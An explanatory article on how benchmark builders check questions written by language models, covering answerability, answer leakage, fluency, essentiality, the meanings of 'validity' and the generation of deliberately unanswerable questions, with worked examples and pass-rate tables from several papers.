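# Quality criteria for benchmark questions written by language models: answerability, fluency, essentiality and validity

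## How models write benchmark questions and how the questions are checked

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers. Developers count how many questions a model answers correctly and compare its score with those of other models. Each item consists of a question, a reference answer and sometimes the text that supports the answer. Researchers write many items by hand or take them from exams and older benchmarks, but language models now write many too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found model-generated material in 31.2% of them.

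Language models write benchmark questions quickly, but enough of the questions are flawed that they need to be checked. Some can't be answered from the text they were based on. Others contain their own answer, refer to a table the reader can't see, or ask for the document's title. Benchmark builders use quality criteria to find and remove such questions, usually by having a language model check them.

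Builders use models to write questions, despite the trouble, because published benchmarks become less useful over time and replacements written by specialists take time and money. Once the best models answer nearly everything, their scores bunch together at the top, which researchers call saturation. The questions also spread across the internet and into training data, so a model may score well from memory, which is called contamination. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, count saturation and cost among the pressures on benchmark builders, along with a newer worry that models increasingly write and judge the tests for other models. Still, using models to write questions saves a lot of time and money. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report that their generator costs $0.005 and takes 0.38 minutes per item. *YourBench* (2025), which presents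 an open-source tool for turning documents into tests, reports imitating seven subject sections of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, for less than $15 in total.

Documents are a good starting point for benchmark questions because many organisations want to test a system on their own files. Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and a language model answers from the results. Filip J. (2026) notes in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* that developers routinely test RAG systems on questions generated from the same collection the system will search. Public tests are a weak substitute. According to *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), models can answer more than half the questions in widely used datasets without retrieving anything, so a system can score well even if its search component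 is poor. When a question is written from a known passage, anyone can also check whether the passage contains the answer.

### One question, from patent to benchmark

Cho and Lee (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the criteria in *RARE* (Redundancy-Aware Retrieval Evaluation). Their pipeline builds document-search tests from company reports, patents, the United States Code and, for comparison, Wikipedia. One question from the patent collection is what material commonly forms the layer on the main part of the anode current collector in a lithium-ion battery. The answer is graphitic carbon.

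To produce an item like this, the pipeline first splits each document into chunks, short stretches of text that a search system stores and retrieves as single units. RARE uses chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The chunks do not overlap, and each split falls between sentences.

A language model then breaks each chunk into atomic facts, the smallest statements that each make one factual claim. "Tesla's headquarters is located in Austin, Texas" is an atomic fact. A sentence that also gave the location of Apple's headquarters would not be one, because it would make two claims. The battery question is based on two atomic facts, that graphitic carbon is commonly used as the negative-electrode material in lithium-ion batteries and that a layer of negative-electrode material covers the main region of the anode current collector.

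Extraction yields far more facts than are needed, about 39,000 from the patents alone. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to pass, fail or score something on a stated criterion, discards facts that are incomplete, trivial or merely about the document, such as a file name. Between 55% and 58% of facts passed in the three specialised collections, compared with 73% in Wikipedia. The judge then ranks the remaining facts on validity, completeness, specificity, clarity and questionability (how well the fact lends itself to a question), and the best three from each chunk go on to the next step.

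RARE is named for its next step, which finds facts that are repeated across documents. Company reports and patents repeat the same facts, and a search system deserves credit for finding the right fact in a different chunk from the one it was taken from. The pipeline looks for other facts of similar meaning, using a deliberately loose similarity threshold, and an LLM judge decides which of them make the same claim. In the finance collection, only 2,221 of the 6,040 selected facts were unique. For each item, the pipeline records every chunk that states a needed fact as acceptable evidence.

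The pipeline then draws 100 facts at random, and a stronger model picks a small group of related facts from them. Each fact in the group counts as one hop, which is a separate fact that a system must find to answer the question. The battery question has two hops, because a system must find what the layer is and what that kind of layer consists of. RARE's questions have one to four hops. For each group, the model writes ten candidate questions that are worded differently but are all meant to depend on the same facts.

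Generating ten candidates for each question kept can be worthwhile because first attempts are poor. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tried to recreate two reading-comprehension datasets with GPT-4 Turbo. In small samples, one of their early prompts for each dataset produced acceptable questions only 25% and 37.5% of the time. They then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a further call to a model. With this filtering and several rounds of prompt revision, the rates rose to 88.7% and 72.8% in larger samples, though more than a quarter of the questions in the weaker set were still defective.

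RARE applies five pass-or-fail checks to the ten candidates and discards any that fail one. The model that checks whether the evidence suffices also writes the reference answer. An LLM judge then ranks the remaining candidates on four qualities, and the pipeline merges the four rankings using rank fusion and keeps the top question. Cho and Lee produced 2,418 items at an average cost of 22 to 35 cents each, depending on the collection.

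*YourBench* gives each writing model a chunk of the document and a summary of the whole. It uses several models so that no single model's style dominates. Each model must supply the question, the answer and exact quotations from the source together. Software then compares the quotations with the source, character by character, and drops items whose quotations match poorly. This comparison needs no LLM judge, so it takes little compute and is predictable. However, it shows only that the quoted words appear in the source, not that they support the answer.

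### Five checks and four qualities

The five checks deal with defects that would make an item unusable. The failing examples below come from Cho and Lee.

| Check | What it requires | A question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual independence | The question makes sense to someone who has not seen the document or its layout. | "According to the table above, which environmental policy is most effective?" |
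| Answer exclusion | The wording contains neither the answer nor a step towards it. | "The founder of Microsoft, Bill Gates, was born in which year?" |
| Information equivalence | Answering takes all of the selected facts and nothing beyond them. | "Who founded Microsoft?", when the selected facts also include Gates's birth year and the company's location |
| Question clarity | Every reference and every comparison has a definite object. | "Who worked in the field longer?" |
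| Answerability | The selected evidence is enough for a clear and unique answer. | "What was the market share after the product launch?", when the chunks give only the launch date and the product's features |

The Gates example does not state the birth year, but it was meant as a two-hop question in which a system finds the founder and then finds when he was born. Naming him removes the first step. The battery question would have the same flaw if it asked what the *negative-electrode* layer on the collector consists of, because a system could answer from the fact about graphitic carbon alone. That version should fail answer exclusion, and also information equivalence, because one of its two facts is no longer needed. The checks overlap, so one wording mistake can make a question fail more than one of them.

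Contextual independence needs a check because the model writes with the passage in front of it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* that a plain request for questions often yields ones that refer to the passage or assume the reader knows its limited scope. They therefore used a longer prompt that requires self-contained questions and bans both loose pronouns and phrases such as "according to the text". RARE's writing prompt similarly tells the model in advance about every check except answerability. The filter is still necessary because models do not reliably follow instructions.

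A question can pass all five checks and still be a poor one. The four ranked qualities serve to choose among the survivors.

| Quality | What it favours | A question that ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | The facts combine into one line of reasoning. | "What were Microsoft's revenues in FY2023 and FY2024, respectively?" |
| Fluency | A person would naturally put the question this way. | "Identify the precise geographical placement of Amazon's principal global operational headquarters." |
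| Essentiality | The question carries no modifier or phrase it does not need. | A question about the four bases of DNA that adds "the intricate and sophisticated blueprint of genetics" |
| Validity | The question asks for something worth knowing. | "What is the title of this document?" |

Ranking selects the best candidate available, so if all the survivors are clumsy, the least clumsy one still enters the benchmark. A pass mark would prevent this. Cho and Lee admit that questions with more hops sometimes read like lists. One of their four-hop examples joins four questions with commas in a single sentence: how Meta matches user accounts, which change to a mobile operating system hurt its advertising, which laws restrict its use of data and what the European Commission decided in July 2023. Such a question should score low on connectivity.

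*Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) uses a similar two-step design but sets a minimum score in the second step. A question must first pass three tests: its answer must not follow from the question itself, must be verifiable, and must be correct. Two LLM judges then award up to 12 points for five qualities, including educational significance. A question is rejected if it scores zero on any quality or if its average falls below 8, regardless of how other questions score.

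### What came from QGEval

Researchers were grading machine-written questions before anyone used such questions to test RAG systems. In *QGEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) wanted a common standard for this grading because earlier studies had each used their own. They first checked a pilot sample of 100 generated questions and found errors in 42. Nearly half of the faulty questions did not fit the answer they were written for, and almost a third were ambiguous.

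They drew up seven dimensions from these errors. Fluency, clarity and conciseness concern the language. Relevance, consistency with the passage, answerability and answer consistency (whether the given answer answers the question) concern the task. Three annotators then scored 3,000 questions on each dimension from 1 to 3, and agreed more closely after a second round of review. Some of the questions were the human-written originals, and the rest came from 14 model set-ups, ranging from small trained models to GPT-4.

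| QGEval dimension | Mean score (of 3) |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.99 |
| Fluency | 2.97 |
| Consistency | 2.93 |
| Conciseness | 2.92 |
| Clarity | 2.91 |
| Answerability | 2.79 |
| Answer consistency | 2.59 |

Scores for relevance and fluency are close to the maximum, while those for answerability and the match with the given answer are lower. The gap is wider in individual models. GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, had the highest fluency score of all 15 sources (2.995) and the lowest for answer consistency (2.157). The models are now old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current ones, but a question's fluency is still no evidence that it is a good item.

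Cho and Lee cite QGEval when they say that models often produce trivial, unnatural or contradictory questions. They do not say that they took RARE's criteria from it, so any link has to be inferred by comparing the definitions. Answerability is nearly the same in both. QGEval's clarity corresponds to question clarity in RARE, and its conciseness corresponds to essentiality, which also targets redundant modifiers. RARE keeps the name fluency but puts less emphasis on correct grammar and more on whether a person would talk that way.

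Validity is only loosely related to relevance. A question earns full marks for relevance only if it asks for information that is crucial to the passage, whereas RARE's validity concerns whether someone would have a reason to ask the question, regardless of what the passage treats as important. Information equivalence is also loosely related to answer consistency, since both test whether the question fits the material the model had to write it from.

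RARE's contextual independence, answer exclusion and connectivity have no counterpart among QGEval's seven dimensions, mostly because the two serve different purposes. QGEval's annotators judged each question with its passage beside it, as in a reading test. Someone using a RAG system has no passage yet when asking a question, and a multi-hop question fails as a test if its wording reveals one of the hops. RARE has no separate check for QGEval's consistency, so another check, most likely answerability, has to catch questions that contradict the source.

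### Three meanings of "validity"

Papers use the word "validity" for three separate things, which causes confusion. In RARE's list of qualities, it means how worthwhile the question is. "What is the title of this document?" is clear and has one correct answer, but it has low validity because the answer gives no information about the subject.

Elsewhere, "validity" more often means that the item is sound, in that it is clear, answerable and correct. *YourBench* reports "question validity" of about 85%, based on three human ratings for each of 2,000 questions. The raters judged whether each question was clear, sensible and supported by the source, but not whether it was worth asking. Gill and colleagues call a question valid if it follows the guidelines originally written for human annotators. Yuan and colleagues call much the same property "faithfulness". "Item soundness" is a safer name than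 "validity" or "faithfulness".

Even within this sense, the percentages are not comparable. Zheng and colleagues measure validity by the share of items that survive their checks, and they kept 14,893 of 16,669 (89%). Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, use a model to rewrite Korean exam questions into harder ones. Only 627 of their 1,964 candidates (32%) passed all the criteria at the first attempt. They apply eleven criteria, six of which concern "question validity", while the others cover such things as whether the new question still needs the same knowledge as the old one. The lower percentage therefore does not show that their model writes worse questions.

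In its third meaning, validity is a property of the whole benchmark. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues apply the term to language models, where a score has construct validity to the degree that it supports claims about the ability being tested. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of it. *YourBench* uses "evaluation validity" in this sense to describe its finding that its imitation exams ranked eight models in the same order as the originals. Cho and Lee also use that phrase, but elsewhere in their paper "validity" alone means the worth of a question. The term "measurement validity" distinguishes this third meaning from the other two.

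Gill and colleagues found that their model-generated material was often valid under the annotation guidelines, and that language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to passages and questions over the human-written ones. But the model's versions were easier for the systems being tested, and the systems ranked in a different order than they did on the human-written versions.

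## Answerability from the supplied text

A question is answerable from its supplied text if the text contains everything a reader needs to answer it (sufficiency) and does not support a second, equally good answer (uniqueness). RARE's answerability check covers both conditions, but a question can fail either one alone.

The market-share question in the list of RARE's checks fails the first condition. The question and text concern the same product, so the pair looks fine at a glance, but the text gives only the launch date and features. Cho and Lee give a similar example, in which the text names a company's chief executive and the question asks where that person worked before.

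An invented passage about two pumps shows how a question can fail the second condition: "Sales of the P1 pump began in March 2021. Sales of the P2 pump began in June 2022. Both pumps run on batteries." The question "Which pump runs on batteries?" is clear, and the passage has enough information to answer it, but P1 and P2 are both correct. If the reference answer is P1, a system that answers P2 is wrongly marked incorrect.

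Insufficient text distorts scores in a different way, because a system gets credit if it guesses correctly or has memorized the fact in training, but not if it finds the right passage and declines to answer.

### Asking an LLM judge

The simplest check is to give an LLM judge the question and the text and ask whether the text is enough to answer the question. Cho and Lee used GPT-5 Nano as the judge, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that wrote the questions. It passed between 92.4% and 98.7% of the candidates, depending on the collection and the number of hops. In the three specialised collections, multi-hop questions failed slightly more often than one-hop questions. The pass rate fell most for legal questions, from 98.0% at one hop to 92.4% at four. It did not decline for Wikipedia questions.

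The answerability check removes few of RARE's candidate questions, far fewer than the check for leaked answers. One likely reason is that the model writes each question from selected facts, so the evidence usually contains the answer. The judge model may also be lenient and pass questions that a careful reader would reject.

*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which generates search tests for company documents, splits the judge's task into smaller decisions. The judge receives only the quotations that the writing model chose as evidence. It decides separately whether the quotations allow a correct answer, whether anything essential is missing, and whether each quotation supports its own part of the answer. This makes it harder for the judge to approve a question merely because the evidence is on the right topic. If a draft fails, the pipeline tries to repair it at most twice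 and rejects it if it still fails.

Some builders also have the model that writes the questions check them. Kim (2026) did this in *STELLA*, a search benchmark built from NASA technical reports. The model first writes a simple question about a 100-token passage, then makes it more specific in two further steps, each time adding a technical term from the passage or a description of one. At every step, it checks its draft against eight rules and revises it if necessary. One rule is that the passage alone must answer the question. The method needs this rule because the descriptions draw on a window of five passages, so a question can pick up details that its own passage lacks.

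Kim compared questions from eight models with and without this self-revision, using an LLM judge to score samples from 1 to 5. GPT-5's answerability score rose from 3.22 to 3.99, and the other three large models also improved. The average answerability score of the four small models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, fell. Kim suggests that small models criticise their own work poorly and sometimes spoil a good first draft. A builder with only a small writing model would probably do better to keep the first draft and have a stronger model judge it. Even GPT-5's revised questions averaged a point below the maximum, so they still needed a separate filter.

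### Answering first and comparing afterwards

A judge that only has to say yes or no can approve a question without working out the answer. A stricter check is to have a model answer the question from the text and then compare its answer with the reference answer. If the two agree, the text is probably sufficient and the reference answer is probably right. If they differ, the comparison alone does not show whether the text is insufficient, a second answer is equally good, the reference answer is wrong, or the model misread the passage.

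This idea came into question generation as a replacement for counting shared words. Researchers used to score a generated question by its resemblance to one a person had written for the same passage, often using BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share. *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can go wrong. Its example passage describes Warsaw as having some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe and as the home of the Children's Memorial Health Institute. The human-written question asks where some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe are.

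| Generated question | Correct answer from the passage | BLEU (0 to 1) | RQUGE (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question with "West-Central Europe" | None | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| A question asking where the Institute is | Warsaw | 0.07 | 1.0 |

RQUGE evaluates a generated question in two stages. First, a question-answering model trained on 20 datasets answers the question from the passage. Then a second model, trained on human ratings of answers, scores how well that answer matches the reference answer. RQUGE doesn't need a human-written question, so it doesn't penalize a generated question for being unusual.

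Three annotators rated 600 generated questions to test the metric. Its correlation with their answerability ratings was 0.604, compared with 0.366 for the next best metric. However, the annotators rated a question as answerable if it named all the important entities, which does not guarantee that the text contains an answer. They also rated how well each question related to the given answer, which is closer to what the comparison measures. Mohammadshahi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.551 with that rating.

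Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura (2023) replaced both stages with a single prompt in *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation*. They objected that RQUGE's score mixed answerability with fluency and relevance, so a low score did not show what was wrong with a question, and that its scorer needed suitable training data for each language and subject. Their prompt has a general-purpose model answer the question from the passage, compare its answer with the reference answer, and then respond "YES" or "NO".

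The researchers first tested the prompt on 200 items from HotpotQA, a multi-hop question dataset. In half of the items, they had replaced the question and answer with those from an unrelated item. GPT-4 judged answerability correctly for 94% of the ordinary questions and 91% of the yes-or-no questions. On 200 questions written by models, its accuracy fell to 88%. It accepted 21 of the 93 model-written questions that the researchers had marked as unanswerable, which is a serious weakness in a filter. Questions about another subject are easy to reject, but models mostly write questions that nearly fit the passage.

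On ordinary questions, answering first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76% to 89% but lowered that of Llama 2, an open model, from 98% to 88%. It had a small effect on GPT-4, in opposite directions for the two kinds of question. Wang and colleagues also used their prompt to rank four question generators, and the ranking matched human judgment. GPT-4 came first by both measures, with 97% of its questions answerable, but last by BLEU.

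Some newer pipelines still use a general-purpose model to check answerability but do not compare its answer with an independent one. In RARE, the model that checks answerability also writes the reference answer, so the check shows only that a model could produce an answer from the evidence.

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write and judge their questions, then had a different model, Claude Opus 5, try to answer the finished questions from the quoted evidence alone. Claude Opus 5 answered between 70% and 97% of them correctly, depending on the document collection. The judge had already rated the quotations sufficient for every question, yet in two of the five collections Claude Opus 5 failed on more than a quarter. A correct answer from a second model is therefore stronger evidence of sufficiency than a judge's approval.

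A failure does not always mean the question is bad, because the answering model can make mistakes and a short quotation can omit context that the full passage supplies. Human-written questions can fail too. On a collection of IBM support notes, Opus 5 answered 61% of them from their marked evidence, compared with 72% of the generated questions.

### Requiring quotations from the source

A third kind of check relies on the quotations that *YourBench* requires with every answer. Software scores each quotation by how closely it matches the best-matching stretch of the source:

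match score = 100 × 2L ÷ (a + b)

Here *a* is the number of characters in the quotation and *b* is the number in the stretch of source text. *L* is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The software compares the quotation with every possible stretch of the source and keeps the highest score. It averages these scores across an item's quotations and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85, or 85 on this scale. An item without quotations scores zero.

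Suppose a model uses the pump passage to ask when sales of the P1 pump began, gives the answer "March 2022", and cites the words "began in March 2022". The passage gives the year as 2021. The quotation is 19 characters long, and its best match is the 18-character stretch "began in March 202", so *L* is 18 and the score is 100 × 36 ÷ 37, or about 97. If the model also quotes "Sales of the P1 pump", an exact copy that scores 100, the average is above 98, and the item passes easily despite the wrong year.

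Loose matching allows harmless copying errors, such as a missing comma, but it also allows a wrong digit. Averaging can also hide a poor match. If two quotations are exact and a third scores only 56, the average is still just over 85. A high score therefore does not guarantee that every quotation is genuine.

A more basic problem is that a genuine quotation may not support the answer. Suppose the model writes a question about the P1's market share after its launch, gives the answer "12%", and cites "Sales of the P1 pump began in March 2021." The quotation matches the source exactly and scores 100, but it doesn't mention market share. The software compares the quotation only with the source, not with the question or the answer. For this reason, the human raters of *YourBench* questions judged separately whether the citations answered the question.

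Sharma and colleagues require an exact match instead, which would have caught the wrong year. Their software records where each quotation begins and ends in the source and repeats the check before it releases the item. All 929 quotations matched in four sets of questions, two generated and two human-written. Sharma and colleagues point out that this does not test whether the answers are correct.

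Their pipeline therefore uses software to confirm that the quotations are real and the judge to decide whether they are enough. This prevents the judge from relying on invented quotations, but the judge can still be wrong about whether the real ones are enough.

### Where the checks go wrong

Any model used to check answerability may overlook a gap in the text because it already knows the answer. Cho and Lee gave their finished questions to GPT-5 Mini without any documents. It answered 73.7% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, 42.3% of the finance questions, 26.1% of the legal questions and 25.0% of the patent questions. These questions are not necessarily defective, since the text may also contain the answers.

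Suppose the text states only that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, and the question asks for the founder's year of birth. A model used as a judge may approve the question because it learned the year in training, even though the text doesn't give it. Comparing an answering model's response with the writing model's answer can fail in the same way, because both may produce 1955 from training. Sharma and colleagues instruct the judge to use only the quotations, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. A closed-book test identifies questions that a model can answer without the text, but it cannot establish whether the text is sufficient.

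Unfamiliar documents reduce the problem. *YourBench* includes 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so that the models it tested could not rely on what they had learned earlier. This protection weakens as developers train new models on later data. Another option is to use invented documents, such as the fictional texts in RepLiQA, one of the collections that Sharma and colleagues used. Opus 5 answered 91% of their generated questions about RepLiQA from the quotations. Memory is much less likely to explain that result than it would be for questions about well-known companies.

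An answer can also change after the benchmark is finished. Cho and Lee give this example of a clearly worded question: "Between Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese, who has directed more feature films to date?" The wording makes clear who and what to compare, but the right answer depends on when someone asks. A text may support an answer that is wrong a few years later, and checking the answer against that text will not reveal the error.

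Facts about the future go out of date even faster. RARE's finance collection includes the fact that Apple expected its Vision Pro headset to be available in early 2024. A question about when the headset "is expected" to arrive made sense when Apple wrote the report but is odd now. A builder can avoid most of these cases by putting the date in the question, as in "What was Amazon's long-term debt on 31 December 2024?" The text and the reference answer then stay correct as the benchmark ages.

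The same precaution helps with a third problem: another document in the collection may give a different answer. RARE's finance collection covers company reports from two years, so a question about Amazon's debt without a date could be answerable from one report but have a different answer in another. An answerability judge given only the selected evidence cannot detect the conflict.

RARE's search for repeated facts makes the list of acceptable evidence more complete, but it does not show that the answer is unique across the collection. The search looks only for facts that make the same claim, so it treats two contradictory facts as different facts, just as it treats two facts on separate subjects.

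Sharma and colleagues found a related difficulty in a collection of legal documents organised by client. Different clients' files contain nearly identical text, so a system can easily take an answer from the wrong client's records. As one measure of the evidence, they gave Opus 5 the three most similar passages from outside the marked evidence and counted how often it failed to answer from them. They call this measure "uniqueness", but it applies to the evidence rather than the answer, since a question can have a single correct answer that several passages give. The figure was 68% in the legal collection, so for almost a third of the questions tested, Opus 5 also reached the right answer from other passages.

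In a reading test, the answer only has to be unique within the passage that the system receives, but in a search test it has to be unique across the whole collection, because the system may find any part of it. Where documents really disagree, a builder can write a question about the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues include questions about whether two sources agree or which of two positions applies.

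### Questions that should have no answer

Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions on purpose, because people ask them and a system should recognise them. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which legal research tools that search documents gave made-up information on 17% to 33% of queries. A benchmark with only answerable questions cannot test whether a system declines to answer when it should.

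Their generator starts from an answerable question that has passed all its checks and makes one controlled change from one of four groups. The examples below apply these changes to the question "When did sales of the P1 pump begin?" and the pump passage.

| Defect | The change | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Ask about an entity, property, condition, time or scope that the documents do not cover. | "What did the P1 pump cost when sales began?" | Decline and explain why. |
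| False premise | Add a claim that the documents contradict. | "In which month of 2019 did sales of the P1 pump begin?" | Correct the claim. |
| Missing detail | Remove the words that identify the subject. | "When did sales of the pump begin?" | Ask which pump. |
| Ambiguous reference | Use a reference that fits more than one thing. | "The P1 and the P2 are both on sale. When did its sales begin?" | Ask which one. |

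The first two defects leave the question without a supported answer. The last two leave it with more than one possible answer, so they are deliberate failures of uniqueness. In a multi-hop question, the generator can place the defect at the first, middle or last hop and make it more or less obvious.

GPT-5.6 Sol then checks the result in two separate roles. In one it verifies that the question has the intended defect, and in the other it tries to answer the question from the documents. The question enters the benchmark only if the model confirms the defect and finds no answer. The second check is necessary because a changed question may have an answer elsewhere in the collection. Failing to find an answer still doesn't prove that none exists, because that would require searching the whole collection.

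The systems that Sharma and colleagues tested were much better at identifying missing evidence and false premises than missing details and ambiguity. On RepLiQA, Opus 5 running in the coding agent Claude Code correctly classified 95% of the questions with missing evidence and all of those with a false premise, but only 42% of those with a missing detail and 62% of the ambiguous ones. On the last two groups, the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 6% and 5%, and Opus 5.5, a newer model that they ran only once, scored 33% and 69%. Each group had between 9 and 13 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the first two groups and the last two is large.

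The generated questions may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable than human-written ones. RepLiQA includes human-written questions whose answers are not in the documents. On 38 of these, the same Opus 5 system was right only 47% of the time, compared with 95% on the 13 generated questions with missing evidence. Changing one detail of an answerable question may leave a gap that is unusually easy to spot. Alternatively, some of the human-written questions may have an answer in the documents.

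## Answer leakage and mismatched evidence

A question with a clear and unique answer in its supplied text can still test very little if its wording contains the answer or if it needs less evidence than its builder intended. Cho and Lee illustrate these faults with questions about Marie Curie. The model that writes the questions has to combine the fact that Curie worked at the University of Paris with the year the university was founded.

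| Question | What a system must find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What year was the university where Marie Curie worked established?" | The university and the year | Sound |
| "When was the University of Paris established?", after a sentence saying that Curie worked there | The year | The wording gives away a step. |
| "What university did Marie Curie work at?" | The university | The year is unnecessary. |
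| "How many students does the university where Marie Curie worked have?" | The university and the number of students | The number of students is not among the facts. |

RARE's answer-exclusion check should catch the second question, and its information-equivalence check the last two.

### When the wording gives the answer away

In the simplest kind of leak, the question contains the whole answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of short factual questions in nine languages, with the requirement that nobody could infer an answer directly from its question. GPT-4o filtered the questions, and native speakers then reviewed them. Even so, the published examples include "In which city is the Tampa Bay Buccaneers team located?", with the answer "Tampa", and a question about the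 ancestral home of the Hwang clan of Hwangju, which is Hwangju County.

Software could catch the Tampa question by searching each question for its reference answer. An exact search would miss the Hwangju question in the original Korean, because the reference answer has an extra syllable, meaning "county", that the question lacks. It would also reject some good questions. *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates multi-hop questions from Wikipedia. One of its examples asks whether Mihály Mosonyi or Franz Liszt was born first. The answer, Liszt, has to appear in the question, but the wording doesn't show which composer is correct.

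Leaked steps are harder to find than leaked answers because the question still doesn't reveal the final answer. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) uses the term "bridge entity" for an intermediate answer that a question depends on but does not name. Its example asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. A system has to find that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, that Drew formed his band in Toronto, and that Greyhound buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal.

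A search that ranks passages by their similarity to this question returns passages about greyhound dogs and a person named Darling, because the question mentions neither Drew nor Toronto. On 3-hop questions from MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, a single search of this kind found all the evidence only 7% of the time. If the question named Toronto, one search for the city's Greyhound terminal would probably be enough to answer it, and the question would no longer test the first two hops.

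A partial leak can get through RARE's filter. One 3-hop question in RedQA, Cho and Lee's finished benchmark, asks how an upgrade to the cryptocurrency Ethereum could affect demand for NVIDIA's new graphics cards. It is meant to depend on three facts:

- The upgrade may lead to more resale of used cards.
- More resale could reduce demand for new cards.
- NVIDIA now serves markets beyond gaming.

But the question itself mentions NVIDIA's "expanded customer base" and the possibility that resale will reduce purchases of new cards. A system only has to find the link between the upgrade and resale, which a reader could almost guess.

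Some benchmark builders try to prevent leaks while the model is writing the questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes questions that test whether a model has lost a fact that developers tried to remove. For a question about which continent Louis Joseph's country of citizenship is in, the prompt replaces France with a placeholder in the chain of facts and tells the writing model not to mention France.

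In *ENOKI*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) told their writing model that a question must not contain its answer or more than one number. A second prompt then screened the questions for leaked answers and several other defects, leaving 6,774 of the 10,926. The paper gives only the total for all defects, so the number of leaks is unknown.

Background information can also leak an answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether RAG systems decline to answer when they should, pairs each question with a scenario. If the question is answerable, the three chunks the scenario is based on must not contain the fact that answers it.

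A question can also reveal where its answer is. If it copies distinctive wording from a passage, a keyword search can find that passage without any understanding of the question. Sharma and colleagues ask the writing model to repair a draft when its word overlap with the passage exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or when it reuses distinctive phrases. Neither problem alone leads to rejection, but a later check rejects questions that reveal the answer or its location.

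A description that replaces a name to avoid a leak may fit more than one thing. For example, "the university where she worked" is ambiguous if the person worked at two universities. A model that avoids leaks can therefore write ambiguous questions instead, which is one reason to check for both leaks and ambiguity.

### Matching the question to the facts

Cho and Lee treat information equivalence as an equation. If *P* is the set of facts provided and *R* is the set required to answer the question, the rule is:

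*R* = *P*

Cho and Lee use the term "information overflow" when *P* contains a fact that the question does not need, and "information underflow" when *R* contains a fact that is not in *P*. The question about student numbers has both faults, because it does not use the year the university began and it needs a figure that is missing.

RARE lists "Who founded Microsoft?" as a case of overflow because answering it does not require knowing Gates's year of birth or that the headquarters are in Redmond. "Where is Microsoft's headquarters located, and when was the founder born?" satisfies the rule because it requires all three facts.

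Listing unnecessary facts as required evidence distorts search scores. RARE's stricter search measure counts a success only if the top ten results include all the required evidence. Suppose a benchmark contains "Who founded Microsoft?" but lists all three facts as required. A system that finds the passage about the founder can answer the question, but it fails on this measure if it misses the passage about Redmond. The item also counts as a 3-hop question, although answering it takes only one hop.

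Missing facts make the supplied evidence insufficient, which the answerability check should also detect. The Ethereum item has this problem. Its reference answer includes the claim that the pressure on sales is concentrated in NVIDIA's gaming business, which appears in none of the three facts.

RARE uses an LLM judge to compare the facts. Sharma and colleagues test more directly whether each piece of evidence is needed, by removing one piece at a time and having a model answer the question from the rest. They define "necessity" as the share of pieces whose removal makes the model answer incorrectly. In the Microsoft example, a model can still name the founder without the fact about Redmond, so that fact is unnecessary.

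A wrong answer after a piece is removed is good evidence that the piece is necessary. A correct answer is weaker evidence that it is unnecessary, because the model may have memorized the removed fact. Memorization also complicates the answerability check.

Shen and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole documents. Each fact in a chain must come from exactly one document, and no document may link two entities that are not adjacent in the chain. Their question "Who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland?" should require one document to identify *Cast Away* and another to identify its director, Robert Zemeckis. A single page connecting Noland with Zemeckis would provide a shortcut. They cite earlier research showing that many supposedly multi-hop questions in HotpotQA can be solved in one hop.

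They also checked the reasoning behind 100 of their generated questions by hand and found it sound for 92. Six of the other eight relied on information just outside the quoted evidence, a small-scale case of underflow. Of the remaining two, one was ambiguous and the other had a factual error.

### How often questions fail

Cho and Lee report how many candidate questions passed each check. Each percentage below covers one collection at one number of hops. For each such combination, GPT-5 wrote ten candidates from each of 300 groups of facts.

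| Check | Collection | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer exclusion | Finance | 74.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Answer exclusion | Patents | 63.0% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Answer exclusion | Legal | 69.8% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 63.4% |
| Answer exclusion | Wikipedia | 80.9% | 72.0% | 63.6% | 56.9% |
| Information equivalence | Finance | 97.2% | 65.5% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
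| Information equivalence | Patents | 98.3% | 65.2% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Information equivalence | Legal | 98.1% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Information equivalence | Wikipedia | 98.8% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 85.9% |

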